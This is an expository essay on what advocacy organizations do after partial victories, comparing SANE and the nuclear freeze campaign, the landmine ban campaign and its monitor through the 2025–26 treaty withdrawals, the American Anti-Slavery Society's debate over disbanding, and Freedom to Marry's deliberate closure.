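Meanwhile, nuclear strategy became a specialty of civilian experts at institutes such as the RAND Corporation, who worked with computer simulations and secret data that ordinary citizens could not follow. Their theory of deterrence was also reassuring, because it held that each side needed only enough surviving weapons to destroy an attacker, so the arms race might end in a stable standoff with the missiles unused indefinitely.

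Boyer's last explanation is the Vietnam War and the rise of the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. In a 1969 Gallup poll on the country's most important problems, 63 percent of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

Not all of these explanations fit the dates. Nuclear power gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967. The public had lost interest by then, so nuclear power and deterrence can help explain why the apathy lasted but hardly why it began. The thaw of 1963 and the end of visible tests fit much better. Vietnam fits only partly. The major escalation came in February 1965, after the Student Peace Union had gone, but a student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin had dropped the nuclear issue in the fall of 1963 to organize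 a rally about Vietnam.

SANE had also lost many of its young supporters before the treaty. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated it. Its board responded by barring communists from membership and revoking the charter of its Greater New York committee. Pauling and other directors resigned, and the student branch broke away. Students who wanted looser and bolder politics formed their own groups, and after the treaty some of them joined Students for a Democratic Society, the main organization of the New Left. Its 1963 manifesto cited the test ban as evidence that the administration deeply wished to avoid nuclear war and could be expected to seek further agreements. Its members could then turn to poverty and to American intervention abroad. The partial victory thus persuaded some of the most energetic activists that the government was already dealing with the rest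 of the problem.

### SANE's turn to Vietnam and back

SANE outlived the Student Peace Union, but it had to decide what to do next. One possibility was to merge with the United World Federalists, who campaigned for world government. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *SANE, Inc. Records* include a folder on the proposed merger from 1963–64. Cousins had argued since 1945 that only a world government could secure human survival. SANE remained a separate organization.

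After the test ban, SANE's attention shifted to Vietnam. In August 1963, an advertisement in the same archive urged readers to press the Senate on the test ban. By February 1965, SANE was publishing one titled "Vietnam: America must decide," and that November it organized what Peace Action, its successor, describes as the largest antiwar demonstration up to that time. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were together the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board discussed them briefly and noted that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended.

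Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, a short encyclopedia article, says that the treaty accelerated a decline in membership and that SANE took up Vietnam to bring back members and money. That would be close to goal displacement. The records that Boyer quotes suggest a different motive. Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament but asked, "is there any choice?" He thought no major progress was realistic elsewhere while the war went on. Both motives may have been present, but a group that wanted only to rebuild its membership would probably have avoided a subject that split its own board. Benjamin Spock, the pediatrician and SANE's co-chairman, drew the group toward the most militant wing of the antiwar movement. Keys and Cousins resigned in 1967, and Spock left soon afterward.

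The shift fits the definition of mission drift, since most of SANE's work moved away from its stated purpose, although the board discussed the change openly and meant it to be temporary. Some members thought SANE was giving up too much, and a few of them formed the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility to do what its president, the physicist David Inglis, said "SANE should have been doing." The committee did not last long. In 1969, by Boyer's account, SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. But it returned to nuclear weapons that same year with a campaign against anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. A 1972 treaty limited each superpower to two such systems.

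SANE's best-documented move away from nuclear weapons came in 1965 and 1966, after most of the public had already lost interest in the issue. Even if its board had kept disarmament at the top of the agenda, its audience would probably still have been small. SANE also doesn't fit the usual prediction from Michels that a declining organization becomes cautious, because some of its leaders became more radical and broke with the officials they had once lobbied. This is closer to the exception Zald and Ash described, in which an organization's leaders become more radical than its members.

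### The freeze campaign

Nuclear weapons became a mass issue again around 1980, as relations with Moscow worsened and officials in Ronald Reagan's new administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, peace groups had already been asking for an American moratorium. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

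She and a colleague drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over the peace groups, then the major interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. To keep the campaign respectable, its organizers put the headquarters in St. Louis and turned down offers of space from groups on the East Coast.

The freeze campaign advanced faster than its organizers had planned. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* estimates that between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the country's voters. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities.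 Support averaged 72 percent in 1983 polls.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, well before the organizers had planned to seek legislation. Cortright (2022) writes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the campaign had little choice but to go along, and that its doubts grew as amendments made the text "muddled and contradictory." The House passed the resolution in May 1983, but it was nonbinding and did not slow the weapons programs. The Republican majority in the Senate defeated a similar resolution.

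The 1984 election went much the same way. Every major Democratic candidate endorsed the freeze. Reagan, who had once said that foreign agents helped instigate the freeze campaign, now presented himself as a man of peace and told Congress that "a nuclear war cannot be won, and must never be fought." He won in a landslide. Voters who liked the freeze could vote for him with fewer misgivings because he seemed to have accepted its main concern.

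The historian Henry Maar, whose book Cortright was reviewing, thinks the defeat did the campaign irreparable damage. Cortright, who ran SANE at the time and so has a stake in the answer, thinks this is overstated. He points out that SANE's membership kept rising after 1984 and that a parallel campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, from 200 to 50. They disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, and only 60,000 people demonstrated in New York when the United Nations held another special session on disarmament in 1988. A membership organization can keep growing for some time after demonstrations shrink, because people who joined at the peak renew and the staff get better at recruiting.

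The freeze organization did not drift in these years as SANE had in 1966. At its 1985 conference it adopted a narrower version of its original demand, asking Congress to cut off money for weapons development, beginning with tests. In 1987 it merged with SANE, and the combined group renamed itself Peace Action in the early 1990s. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles.

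### Whether Washington absorbed the movement or gave way to it

David Meyer's *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) attributes the end of the freeze movement to the structure of American government. James Madison's constitution divides power among many bodies, so a protest movement can easily get a hearing somewhere. Some of its members gain access to Congress, while officials and politicians marginalize others and remove the political challenge from its demand. The movement breaks up as its moderates take part in hearings and votes that are often little more than ritual. The House resolution, for example, gave supporters a vote to celebrate, but as amended it did not commit anyone to act.

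Meyer and Douglas Imig extend the argument to organizations in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* (1993). They observe that activists founded both SANE and the freeze's national office to coordinate other groups, but each soon had its own staff, needed its own income, and competed with those groups for the same donors. "Organizations generally survive at the expense of the movements that create them," they write. When money grows scarce, such organizations moderate their aims to keep their funders and their access to legislators. They lose touch with local activists, who in turn lose their organizational base.

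Their data do not test that claim. They collected the founding dates of 196 advocacy groups in fields such as civil rights, consumer protection and animal rights, and found that the foundings came in waves. This is reasonable evidence that political conditions affect when people start groups, although directories of existing groups overrepresent recent ones because many older groups no longer exist. None of the groups came from the peace movement, and founding dates do not show whether a group later weakened the movement around it.

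Wittner thinks the freeze campaign won. His best evidence is what officials said and feared. Reagan first declared that a nuclear war could not be won in April 1982, about a month after the senators announced their resolution. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons program and possibly to Reagan's reelection in 1984. He said it had organized a "huge effort" against the campaign. In the fall of 1983, as protests spread through Europe, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

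The missile treaty grew out of an attempt to outmaneuver protesters. In 1981 the administration made an offer, later known as the zero option, to cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the History News Network, a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. Gorbachev agreed to it in 1987. Wittner adds that Gorbachev met often with Western peace leaders and said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations.

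Wittner makes a strong case that the movement changed Reagan's language, but a weaker one that it produced the treaties. Reagan's remark about eliminating nuclear weapons could also reflect his own dislike of them, and Gorbachev had economic reasons to want a cheaper arms race. Wittner's claim that the campaign had "succeeded in securing its objectives" by the early 1990s goes too far. The United States tested weapons until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted his argument but disagreed with him on important points.

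Meyer and Wittner disagree less than they first appear to. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer credits the movement with restoring arms control in the early 1980s, and so giving Gorbachev room for the reforms that ended the Cold War. He had earlier called the result "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible," in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012). He adds that each concession makes the next one harder to win, because people stop marching when the authorities appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. He thinks arms control even protected the arms race from protest, and he cites the rise in testing after 1963 as one example.

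Meyer's account explains why the public left better than it explains what the organizations did. In both episodes, people left after the government had visibly acted on the danger, and it would be hard to blame SANE's staff for that in 1964 or the freeze campaign's staff in 1985. Co-optation fairly describes what happened to the freeze campaign's demand in the House, where amendments changed it, but the campaign itself went back to asking for binding limits two years later.

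The strongest argument for keeping such organizations alive is what Peace Action did in 1992. With only a fraction of the freeze's following, it helped steer a law through Congress that cut off money for underground tests, which SANE had originally wanted to end but the 1963 treaty still allowed. Most countries signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The ban had taken nearly forty years, during which the organization changed its name several times, and it needed people who still knew the subject when political conditions improved.

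### The groups and the treaties in 2026

The 1963 treaty is still in force. The United States signed the comprehensive test ban, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Three later agreements between Washington and Moscow have ended. The United States left the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The cuts in nuclear weapons have mostly lasted. The world had roughly 12,500 in 2023, less than a fifth of the peak.

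After the merger, Peace Action took on a much longer list of causes, including military spending, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and peace between Israelis and Palestinians. Most of the detailed work on nuclear weapons is now done by "a professional niche community," as Robinson, herself a senior official of the Arms Control Association, calls it. She thinks much of the old urgency has gone. An article from the University of Notre Dame (December 2025) called for a new popular movement to stop governments from rebuilding and expanding their arsenals, and recommended the test-ban and freeze campaigns as models.

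## The landmine campaign after the 1997 treaty

The 1963 test ban left its supporters without an obvious next task, but the campaigners who won a treaty against landmines in 1997 could monitor whether governments complied with it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a worldwide network of organizations, has reported on compliance every year since 1999. Five European governments nevertheless gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by late February 2026.

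### A campaign made of organizations

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Six organizations that had seen the results in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists the founders as Handicap International (now Humanity & Inclusion), Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They recruited others, and the network is now active in more than 100 countries.

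United Nations talks on mines had produced only modest limits, because every participating state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass those talks and return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the ban on December 3 and 4, 1997. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, had won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

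The landmine campaign has lasted 29 years since the treaty, although Zald and Ash would have expected a campaign created by other organizations to be fragile after its victory. One likely reason is that the treaty did not finish the members' own work. MAG still had mines to clear, and Handicap International had survivors to help.

### What the treaty requires

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, took effect on March 1, 1999. Its members promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, even in war. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land under their control within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear it. They must report regularly on their progress, and those able to must help care for survivors. The treaty does not cover mines that only vehicles set off, and it lets members keep some antipersonnel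 mines for training.

A government cannot exempt itself from particular clauses when it joins the treaty. It can withdraw on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice period ends.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, and North and South Korea never joined the treaty. American governments argued that they still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. The treaty was a partial victory because it bound most of the world's governments but not the largest military powers, and millions of mines were still in the ground or in storage.

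The campaign says openly that once it had the treaty, it turned to persuading the remaining countries to join and making sure that members complied. Its ultimate aim, a world without landmines, stayed the same.

### How the Landmine Monitor works

The campaign created the Landmine Monitor in June 1998, before the treaty took effect, and published the first report the next year. Governments had not set up an inspectorate, and the Monitor became the treaty's monitoring system in practice, although it has no legal powers.

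Work on the Monitor's 2025 edition began in January. More than a dozen researchers, with help from local campaigners, covered more than 30 countries. Researchers mostly collect public information, including the reports that governments file under the treaty. Some make field visits, but the Monitor does not send anyone into a war zone. Editors divide the material into parts on government policy, the effects of mines, and funding. Senior staff and a committee of five member organizations then review the text. The campaign published the 2025 edition as treaty members opened their annual meeting in Geneva, where delegates could question one another about it. Governments can send corrections at any time.

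For each country, the researchers record whether the government or an armed group has used, made or transferred mines, how many mines the government still holds, and whether it has passed a law to enforce the ban. They also record how much land is dangerous, whether clearance is on schedule, how many people mines have killed or injured, and what help survivors receive. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by March 1, 2008, and Ukraine by June 1, 2010. The 2025 edition lists both as still in violation. More than 50 members have no adequate law to enforce the treaty.

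The treaty's deadlines gave the campaign years of work closely tied to its original aim. Outsiders can check the tables in Landmine Monitor against the promises governments made in 1997, whereas the Townsend clubs' card parties gave no measure of progress toward a pension. But the goal displacement Merton described can still arise, because the staff can publish a good report every year whether or not anyone acts on it. Myanmar's armed forces, for example, have used mines every year since the first edition.

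### What the counts show

By 2025, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

Clearance has been slower. According to Global Rift, 99 states had mined land in 1999. The 2025 edition of *Landmine Monitor* listed 54 states and three other areas. According to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), the 2026 edition lists at least 65 states and areas with "suspected or confirmed" contamination, a broader category that may explain some of the apparent increase.

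Members declared 1,115 square kilometers of land safe in 2024 and destroyed at least 105,640 mines in the process. They released four-fifths of that land through non-technical survey, gathering evidence without searching the ground about where mines are likely to be. This is a sensible way to avoid digging up safe fields, but it means that deminers did not search most of the total. For 2025, MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives 163 square kilometers of physical clearance and 115,000 mines destroyed, from a separate annual survey.

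In 2014 the treaty's members set a goal of finishing all mine clearance by 2025. Only five finished in the following decade. Oman finished in 2025, the first to do so since 2020, and Croatia finished in March 2026. Katrin Atkins, a senior researcher at the Monitor, told UN News (2025) that 2030 seemed to have replaced 2025 as the target.

The casualty figures are the worst of the three. Common Dreams reports that the Monitor has recorded 165,724 people killed or injured since 1999, or about 6,400 a year through 2024. The count for 2024 was 6,279. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties for 2025, including at least 1,955 deaths, so the most recent year was worse than the average since the treaty began.

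That does not mean the treaty failed, because the count includes unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover, and improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, together half the total. Neither country has joined the treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than 50 percent as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which the campaign set out to abolish, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

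### The extension to cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode endanger civilians much as mines do. In 2008 governments agreed on a treaty against these weapons, which MAG notes was inspired by the landmine treaty. That year the Landmine Monitor also became the research arm of the Cluster Munition Coalition, a sister campaign. The Monitor published its first separate report on cluster munitions in 2010 and added them to its name. The landmine campaign and the Coalition merged in January 2011.

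This was not goal succession, because the campaign had neither achieved nor given up its first aim. Nor was it clearly drift, because the campaign announced the change, kept publishing a full annual landmine report, and took on a problem that required many of the same skills. Deminers clear both weapons, and survivors of either need the same surgeons and artificial limbs. The March of Dimes, by contrast, stopped paying for long-term polio care after it expanded.

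The merger may still have weakened the landmine work, since a small staff now follows two treaties, and only a breakdown of the staff's time and money would show whether it did. Cluster munitions have hardly been a pretext for keeping the campaign going, though. MAG (2026) reported that they killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times the previous year's figure.

### Five governments leave

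On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on April 1, saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but should have more ways to prepare for changes.

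The three Baltic states, Finland and Poland were the first countries to leave the treaty. The Baltic states gave formal notice on June 27, 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on December 27. Finland gave notice on July 10 and left on January 10, 2026, and Poland gave notice on August 20 and left on February 20, 2026.

The governments had a serious argument that the treaty restricts only one side of a possible war, since Russia is not a member and has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage."

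Their own armed forces had recently seen less need for mines. Latvia's military reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving the treaty. Its commander said that more efficient weapons were available, mines did little against armored units, and soldiers would have to watch minefields around the clock. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Russia's invasion was almost three years old when the Estonian commander spoke, so it does not by itself explain why the advice changed by March 2025. Finland's government finished a review that month and did not publish it.

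Ukraine could not withdraw while it was at war, so in July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The campaign replied that governments had written the treaty to apply in wartime and had included no power to suspend it.

The United States also loosened its policy. In late 2024, it sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines as a limited exception to its ban on transferring them. On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use some types of these mines without geographic limits (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

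### The campaign's response

The campaign tried to persuade the five governments to stay. At a treaty meeting in June 2025, it presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe and an appeal from 21 prominent people, including Axworthy. It had also published a statement of concern by 101 Nobel laureates. None of the five changed course. According to Humanity & Inclusion's *ICBL Condemns Latvia’s Decision to Withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty*, a Latvian parliamentary committee heard the campaign only hours before the decision.

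The campaigners also blamed the governments that stayed in the treaty. At least 22 expressed concern, but the 2025 Monitor called the public reaction "relatively muted." Humanity & Inclusion's *No to the return of antipersonnel landmines* accused them of failing to defend the treaty. When members met that December, their final report expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak.

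### Who pays for the monitoring

Governments pay for much of the Monitor's work. Its list of funders on November 1, 2025, includes Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, the Holy See and unnamed private donors, but gives no amounts. American money could go only to research on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, not to the part of the report that examines governments' policies.

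The theory of co-optation suggests that an organization that depends on the governments it watches may soften its criticism of them. The 2025 edition shows little sign of this in the American case, since it explains how the transfers to Ukraine contradicted the United States' own policy. Its criticism of the five departing states is a weaker test, because none of them is on the list.

Some of the campaign's members have a larger financial interest in mine action, which includes clearance, warnings to civilians and help for survivors. Foreign donors gave $761 million for it in 2024, and two-thirds went through international nonprofits such as MAG. In 2025 the United States, the largest donor, froze its funding, and several programs closed. Ruth Bottomley, who studies funding for the Monitor, expected that all affected states could receive less in 2026, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties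 hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). By November 2026 MAG was reporting that donors increasingly favored a few countries at war over other heavily mined ones. These figures cover the whole field, so they do not show how the campaign's own budget changed.

### What a monitor can do when members leave

The Monitor has most influence over governments that want to remain members in good standing. Ukraine's suspension broke the treaty's rules, as the other members formally declared in December 2025. The declaration did not stop Ukraine from using mines, as the 2026 edition found, but it made it harder for other governments to cite the suspension as a precedent. The five withdrawals broke no rule, so the researchers had no violation to report and could only publish the evidence against withdrawing, including the generals' earlier advice.

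Good compliance also did little to predict which governments would stay in the treaty. All five that withdrew had regularly attended treaty meetings, voted for the yearly United Nations resolution supporting the ban, and condemned Russia's use of mines. But there were other warnings: Latvia debated leaving in early 2024, and a public initiative in Finland called for withdrawal later that year. A campaign that wants to prevent withdrawals probably has to follow defense ministries and parliaments at least as closely as treaty reports, and make its case before ministers commit themselves.

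In the year to November 2026, five countries left the treaty and Lebanon joined, leaving 162 members. The five no longer have to report on their mines, so the researchers will have less official information about those countries, but they can still cover them, as they have always covered nonmembers. The 2025 edition listed 12 countries outside the treaty that make or acquire antipersonnel mines, or reserve the right to. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to start production.

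## Closing down after victory: the American Anti-Slavery Society and Freedom to Marry

The March of Dimes, SANE and the landmine campaign all carried on after their victories, but some organizations close instead. The American Anti-Slavery Society voted to continue in 1865, when slavery was ending, and disbanded in 1870, when Black men had won the right to vote. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, closed eight months after the Supreme Court ruling it had worked for. Closing prevents an organization from putting its own survival ahead of its aim, but also leaves it unable to help if opponents later undo the victory, as opponents of Black voting rights did in the South.

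### The dispute of May 1865

William Lloyd Garrison, a Boston newspaper editor, helped found the society in 1833. In January 1865 Congress approved the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery, and sent it to the states to ratify. Some members thought their work was nearly over. Henry Clarke Wright wrote to Garrison in March that it was fitting for the society to die with slavery. In April Garrison and Wendell Phillips, a Boston reformer and orator, signed the notice of the *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*. It listed three proposals: to dissolve at once, to wait until ratification was official, or to continue until Black Americans had all their civil rights.

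The delegates met in New York in May. Garrison agreed that abolitionists should work for Black suffrage, but he thought it "an absurdity to maintain an anti-slavery society after slavery is dead." A week earlier, his ally Oliver Johnson had written to advise him to make clear that members who dissolved the society would be adjusting to their duties, not shirking them, and to raise suffrage in a way that gave him the upper hand over Phillips. Both sides wanted Black men to vote, but they disagreed about whether this society should go on campaigning for it.

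Phillips offered a rival resolution to continue until "the liberty of the negro" was "beyond peril." On this view, freedom was incomplete without the vote, because freed people would have no power over the legislatures that made their laws. The fullest surviving version of the argument is *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth?*, a speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838 and become a leading abolitionist speaker. "Slavery is not abolished until the black man has the ballot," he told the delegates. He gave examples of what a Southern state could do without breaking the new amendment. It could bar Black witnesses from court, so that a white man could attack a Black family in their home and go free if no white person saw him. Northern states such as Illinois and Indiana had passed laws of that kind. It could also forbid Black people to carry arms or defend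 themselves. White Southerners seemed loyal, he said, only while Black soldiers stood among them.

Douglass also answered the charge that suffrage was a new cause. Almost the first job the society gave him, more than twenty years earlier, was to fight a proposed constitution for Rhode Island because it contained the word "white." Members had counted that as antislavery work. Edmund Quincy, now on Garrison's side, had once said that Massachusetts was a slave state as long as "white" remained in its statutes.

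Samuel May, another of Garrison's allies, pointed out an inconsistency in Douglass's position. The night before, Douglass had questioned the long-range aims of a new society to aid freed people, and May took him to fear that it would outlive its usefulness. Yet Douglass would not consider closing the American Anti-Slavery Society, which was already 32 years old.

The society's 1833 constitution supports Douglass and Phillips's position. It called for the entire abolition of slavery and also committed members to removing prejudice so that Black Americans could share civil and religious equality with whites. Continuing to campaign for the vote was therefore not mission drift. The delegates rejected Garrison's resolution by 118 votes to 48. They still wanted him as president, but he declined, and Phillips took his place.

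### From one amendment to the next

Garrison closed his newspaper, *The Liberator*, at the end of 1865. In its *Valedictory*, he told readers that they were giving up a weekly means of communication but none of their principles. A month later he asked the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society to disband as well. Osborne's *In Boston, the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society rejects a proposal to disband* reports that Phillips again led the successful opposition.

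After the vote to continue, many of Garrison's supporters left with him. A biographical entry by the historian James Brewer Stewart, reproduced on Dickinson College's history site House Divided, describes the society that Phillips took over as "much depleted." Phillips gave nearly all his energy to Black equality for the next five years. By May 1869 the society had a specific goal again, the ratification of the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying the vote because of race. Two United States senators came to its annual meeting that month and urged the delegates to support ratification, according to the editors of Douglass's papers.

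The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in early 1870, and the executive committee decided that the society's work was complete. Members gathered in New York on April 9 for a day of hymns, letters and reminiscences so cheerful that one newspaper compared it to an Irish wake. They disbanded the society by a nearly unanimous vote.

In his speech that day, *A Reform Absolutely Complete*, Douglass said he seemed to be living in a new world. Black men could now testify, sit on juries, vote and hold office. He admitted he sometimes trembled at the future, but the political danger he described was that Democrats would win over Black voters with flattery. He hoped members would bring the same spirit to work for American Indians and women.

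In 1865 Douglass had warned against this kind of confidence. He reminded the delegates that the Constitution already promised citizens of Massachusetts their rights in South Carolina, but that South Carolinians would throw out anyone who went there to claim them. The same objection applied to the Fifteenth Amendment. Douglass had more reason for hope in 1870, because federal troops were still in the South and Black men were winning elections there. But his test in 1865 had been whether white legislatures could take the new rights away once they regained power, and an amendment alone could not prevent that.

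### Whether a surviving society could have protected Black voters

Congress passed strong laws in 1870 and 1871 to protect Black voters, and federal prosecutors and soldiers broke up much of the first Ku Klux Klan. A depression began in 1873, and Democrats won the House of Representatives the next year. In 1876 the Supreme Court narrowed the government's power to punish private violence, and in 1877 President Hayes stopped using troops to protect the last Republican governments in the South. Starting with Mississippi in 1890, Southern states got around the Fifteenth Amendment by adopting new constitutions with poll taxes and literacy tests that did not mention race. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

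Historians differ on how much of this Northerners could have prevented. William Gillette's *Retreat from Reconstruction* (1979) puts much of the blame on the federal government, which enforced its own laws weakly and inconsistently. If he is right, steady pressure on Northern politicians might have helped, and the society had decades of practice at that. Eric Foner's *Reconstruction* (1988) gives more weight to forces that a reform society could hardly have controlled, including the depression, labor conflict in the North and organized violence in the South.

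Some abolitionists continued to speak out after the society closed. In January 1875 Phillips defended the use of federal troops in Louisiana at a protest meeting in Boston, where he had made his name, and faced a largely hostile audience. James McPherson's *The Abolitionist Legacy* (1975) shows that many former abolitionists and their children went on supporting Black schools and colleges in the South for decades. Their work therefore continued through other channels, but schools could not protect voters at the polls.

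It is also hard to blame the closure for the first losses, because the government's strongest enforcement came in the two years after the society disbanded. Even if the society had stayed open, it probably could not have saved Reconstruction in the 1870s. By the time support for Reconstruction collapsed, a depleted group of aging reformers would have been trying to persuade voters who were worried about their jobs and tired of the South.

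The society might have had a better chance later. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, and the following January the Senate set it aside by a single vote. An organized Northern constituency could conceivably have changed one vote, though some of the Republicans who deserted the bill cared more about silver coinage. Even if the bill had passed, it would have needed a government willing to enforce it. The society would also have had to survive another twenty years with little prospect of success. Peace Action's role in the 1992 limits on nuclear testing suggests that this kind of patience can work, but it is one case, and Peace Action did not have to overcome armed opponents.

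### A campaign designed to end

Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who had argued for same-sex marriage in his 1983 law school thesis, launched Freedom to Marry in 2003 with the single aim of winning it nationwide. According to the organization's own history, *Winning the Freedom to Marry Nationwide*, it started with a $2.5 million challenge grant from a foundation, which was then the largest foundation award in the gay rights movement's history.

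An earlier defeat shaped the plan. In 1996 a court in Hawaii ruled for same-sex couples, but voters undid the victory by amending the state constitution before any of them could marry. Wolfson concluded that a court ruling was of little use if its supporters could not defend it. His campaign therefore aimed to win marriage in enough states, and persuade enough of the public, for the Supreme Court or Congress to settle the question for the whole country. Public support rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 63 percent in 2015, and same-sex couples could marry in 37 states by the time the Supreme Court took up the question. The campaign credits its strategy for this, but other organizations' lawyers brought most of the cases, so its share of the credit is hard to judge.

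On June 26, 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Two weeks later, more than a thousand people celebrated the victory and Freedom to Marry's "going out of business" at a party.

Wolfson had always said that the organization would close once it won. "We weren't just going to flail around trying to keep ourselves in business," he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015), and he thought the promise was one reason the campaign succeeded. That is plausible, since a campaign that has promised to close is less of a threat to other groups in the competition for donors that Meyer and Imig described. But nobody has tested the idea, and Wolfson was explaining his own success.

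### How Freedom to Marry passed on what it had

Freedom to Marry had about 30 employees, according to Metro Weekly (2015). In January 2015, five months before the ruling, Wolfson told them that they would receive at least three months' pay after it and could use the time to look for other jobs. He worried that the prospect of unemployment would distract them when the campaign most needed them. After the ruling he helped place them at other nonprofits. Some went to Freedom for All Americans, a new group that campaigned against discrimination and started out in Freedom to Marry's New York office. Wolfson's employees had much less to fear from losing their jobs than Michels's party officials did, because other organizations were trying to hire them.

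By October the campaign had closed its Washington office and stopped accepting donations. Wolfson says in *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened* that the campaign gave most of its remaining money to partner organizations and used the rest to start a fund for marriage campaigns in other countries. He then taught at Georgetown's law school and advised other movements.

The campaign gave its records to Yale University and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on an oral history. According to Dallas Voice, every staff member who had taken part in the victory helped organize the archives and write detailed analyses of the work. The campaign published the analyses on a website for other movements to use. Wolfson had expected to finish this work by the end of 2015, but the campaign's last day was February 29, 2016.

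The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had sponsored the federal lawsuit against California's ban on same-sex marriage, also chose to close, but with less warning. It announced the decision in August 2015 (The Advocate, 2015).

### The groups that stayed open

Most gay rights groups had broader aims and carried on. The Human Rights Campaign, the largest, has continued to defend same-sex marriage along with its other work. A few years before the ruling, the Arcus Foundation had begun moving its grants from marriage to human rights abroad and social justice at home, and it was planning a large program on transgender rights. State groups that had already won marriage found the change harder. The Equality Federation, which supports them, spent a year helping them decide what to do next and published the lessons in *What's Next*.

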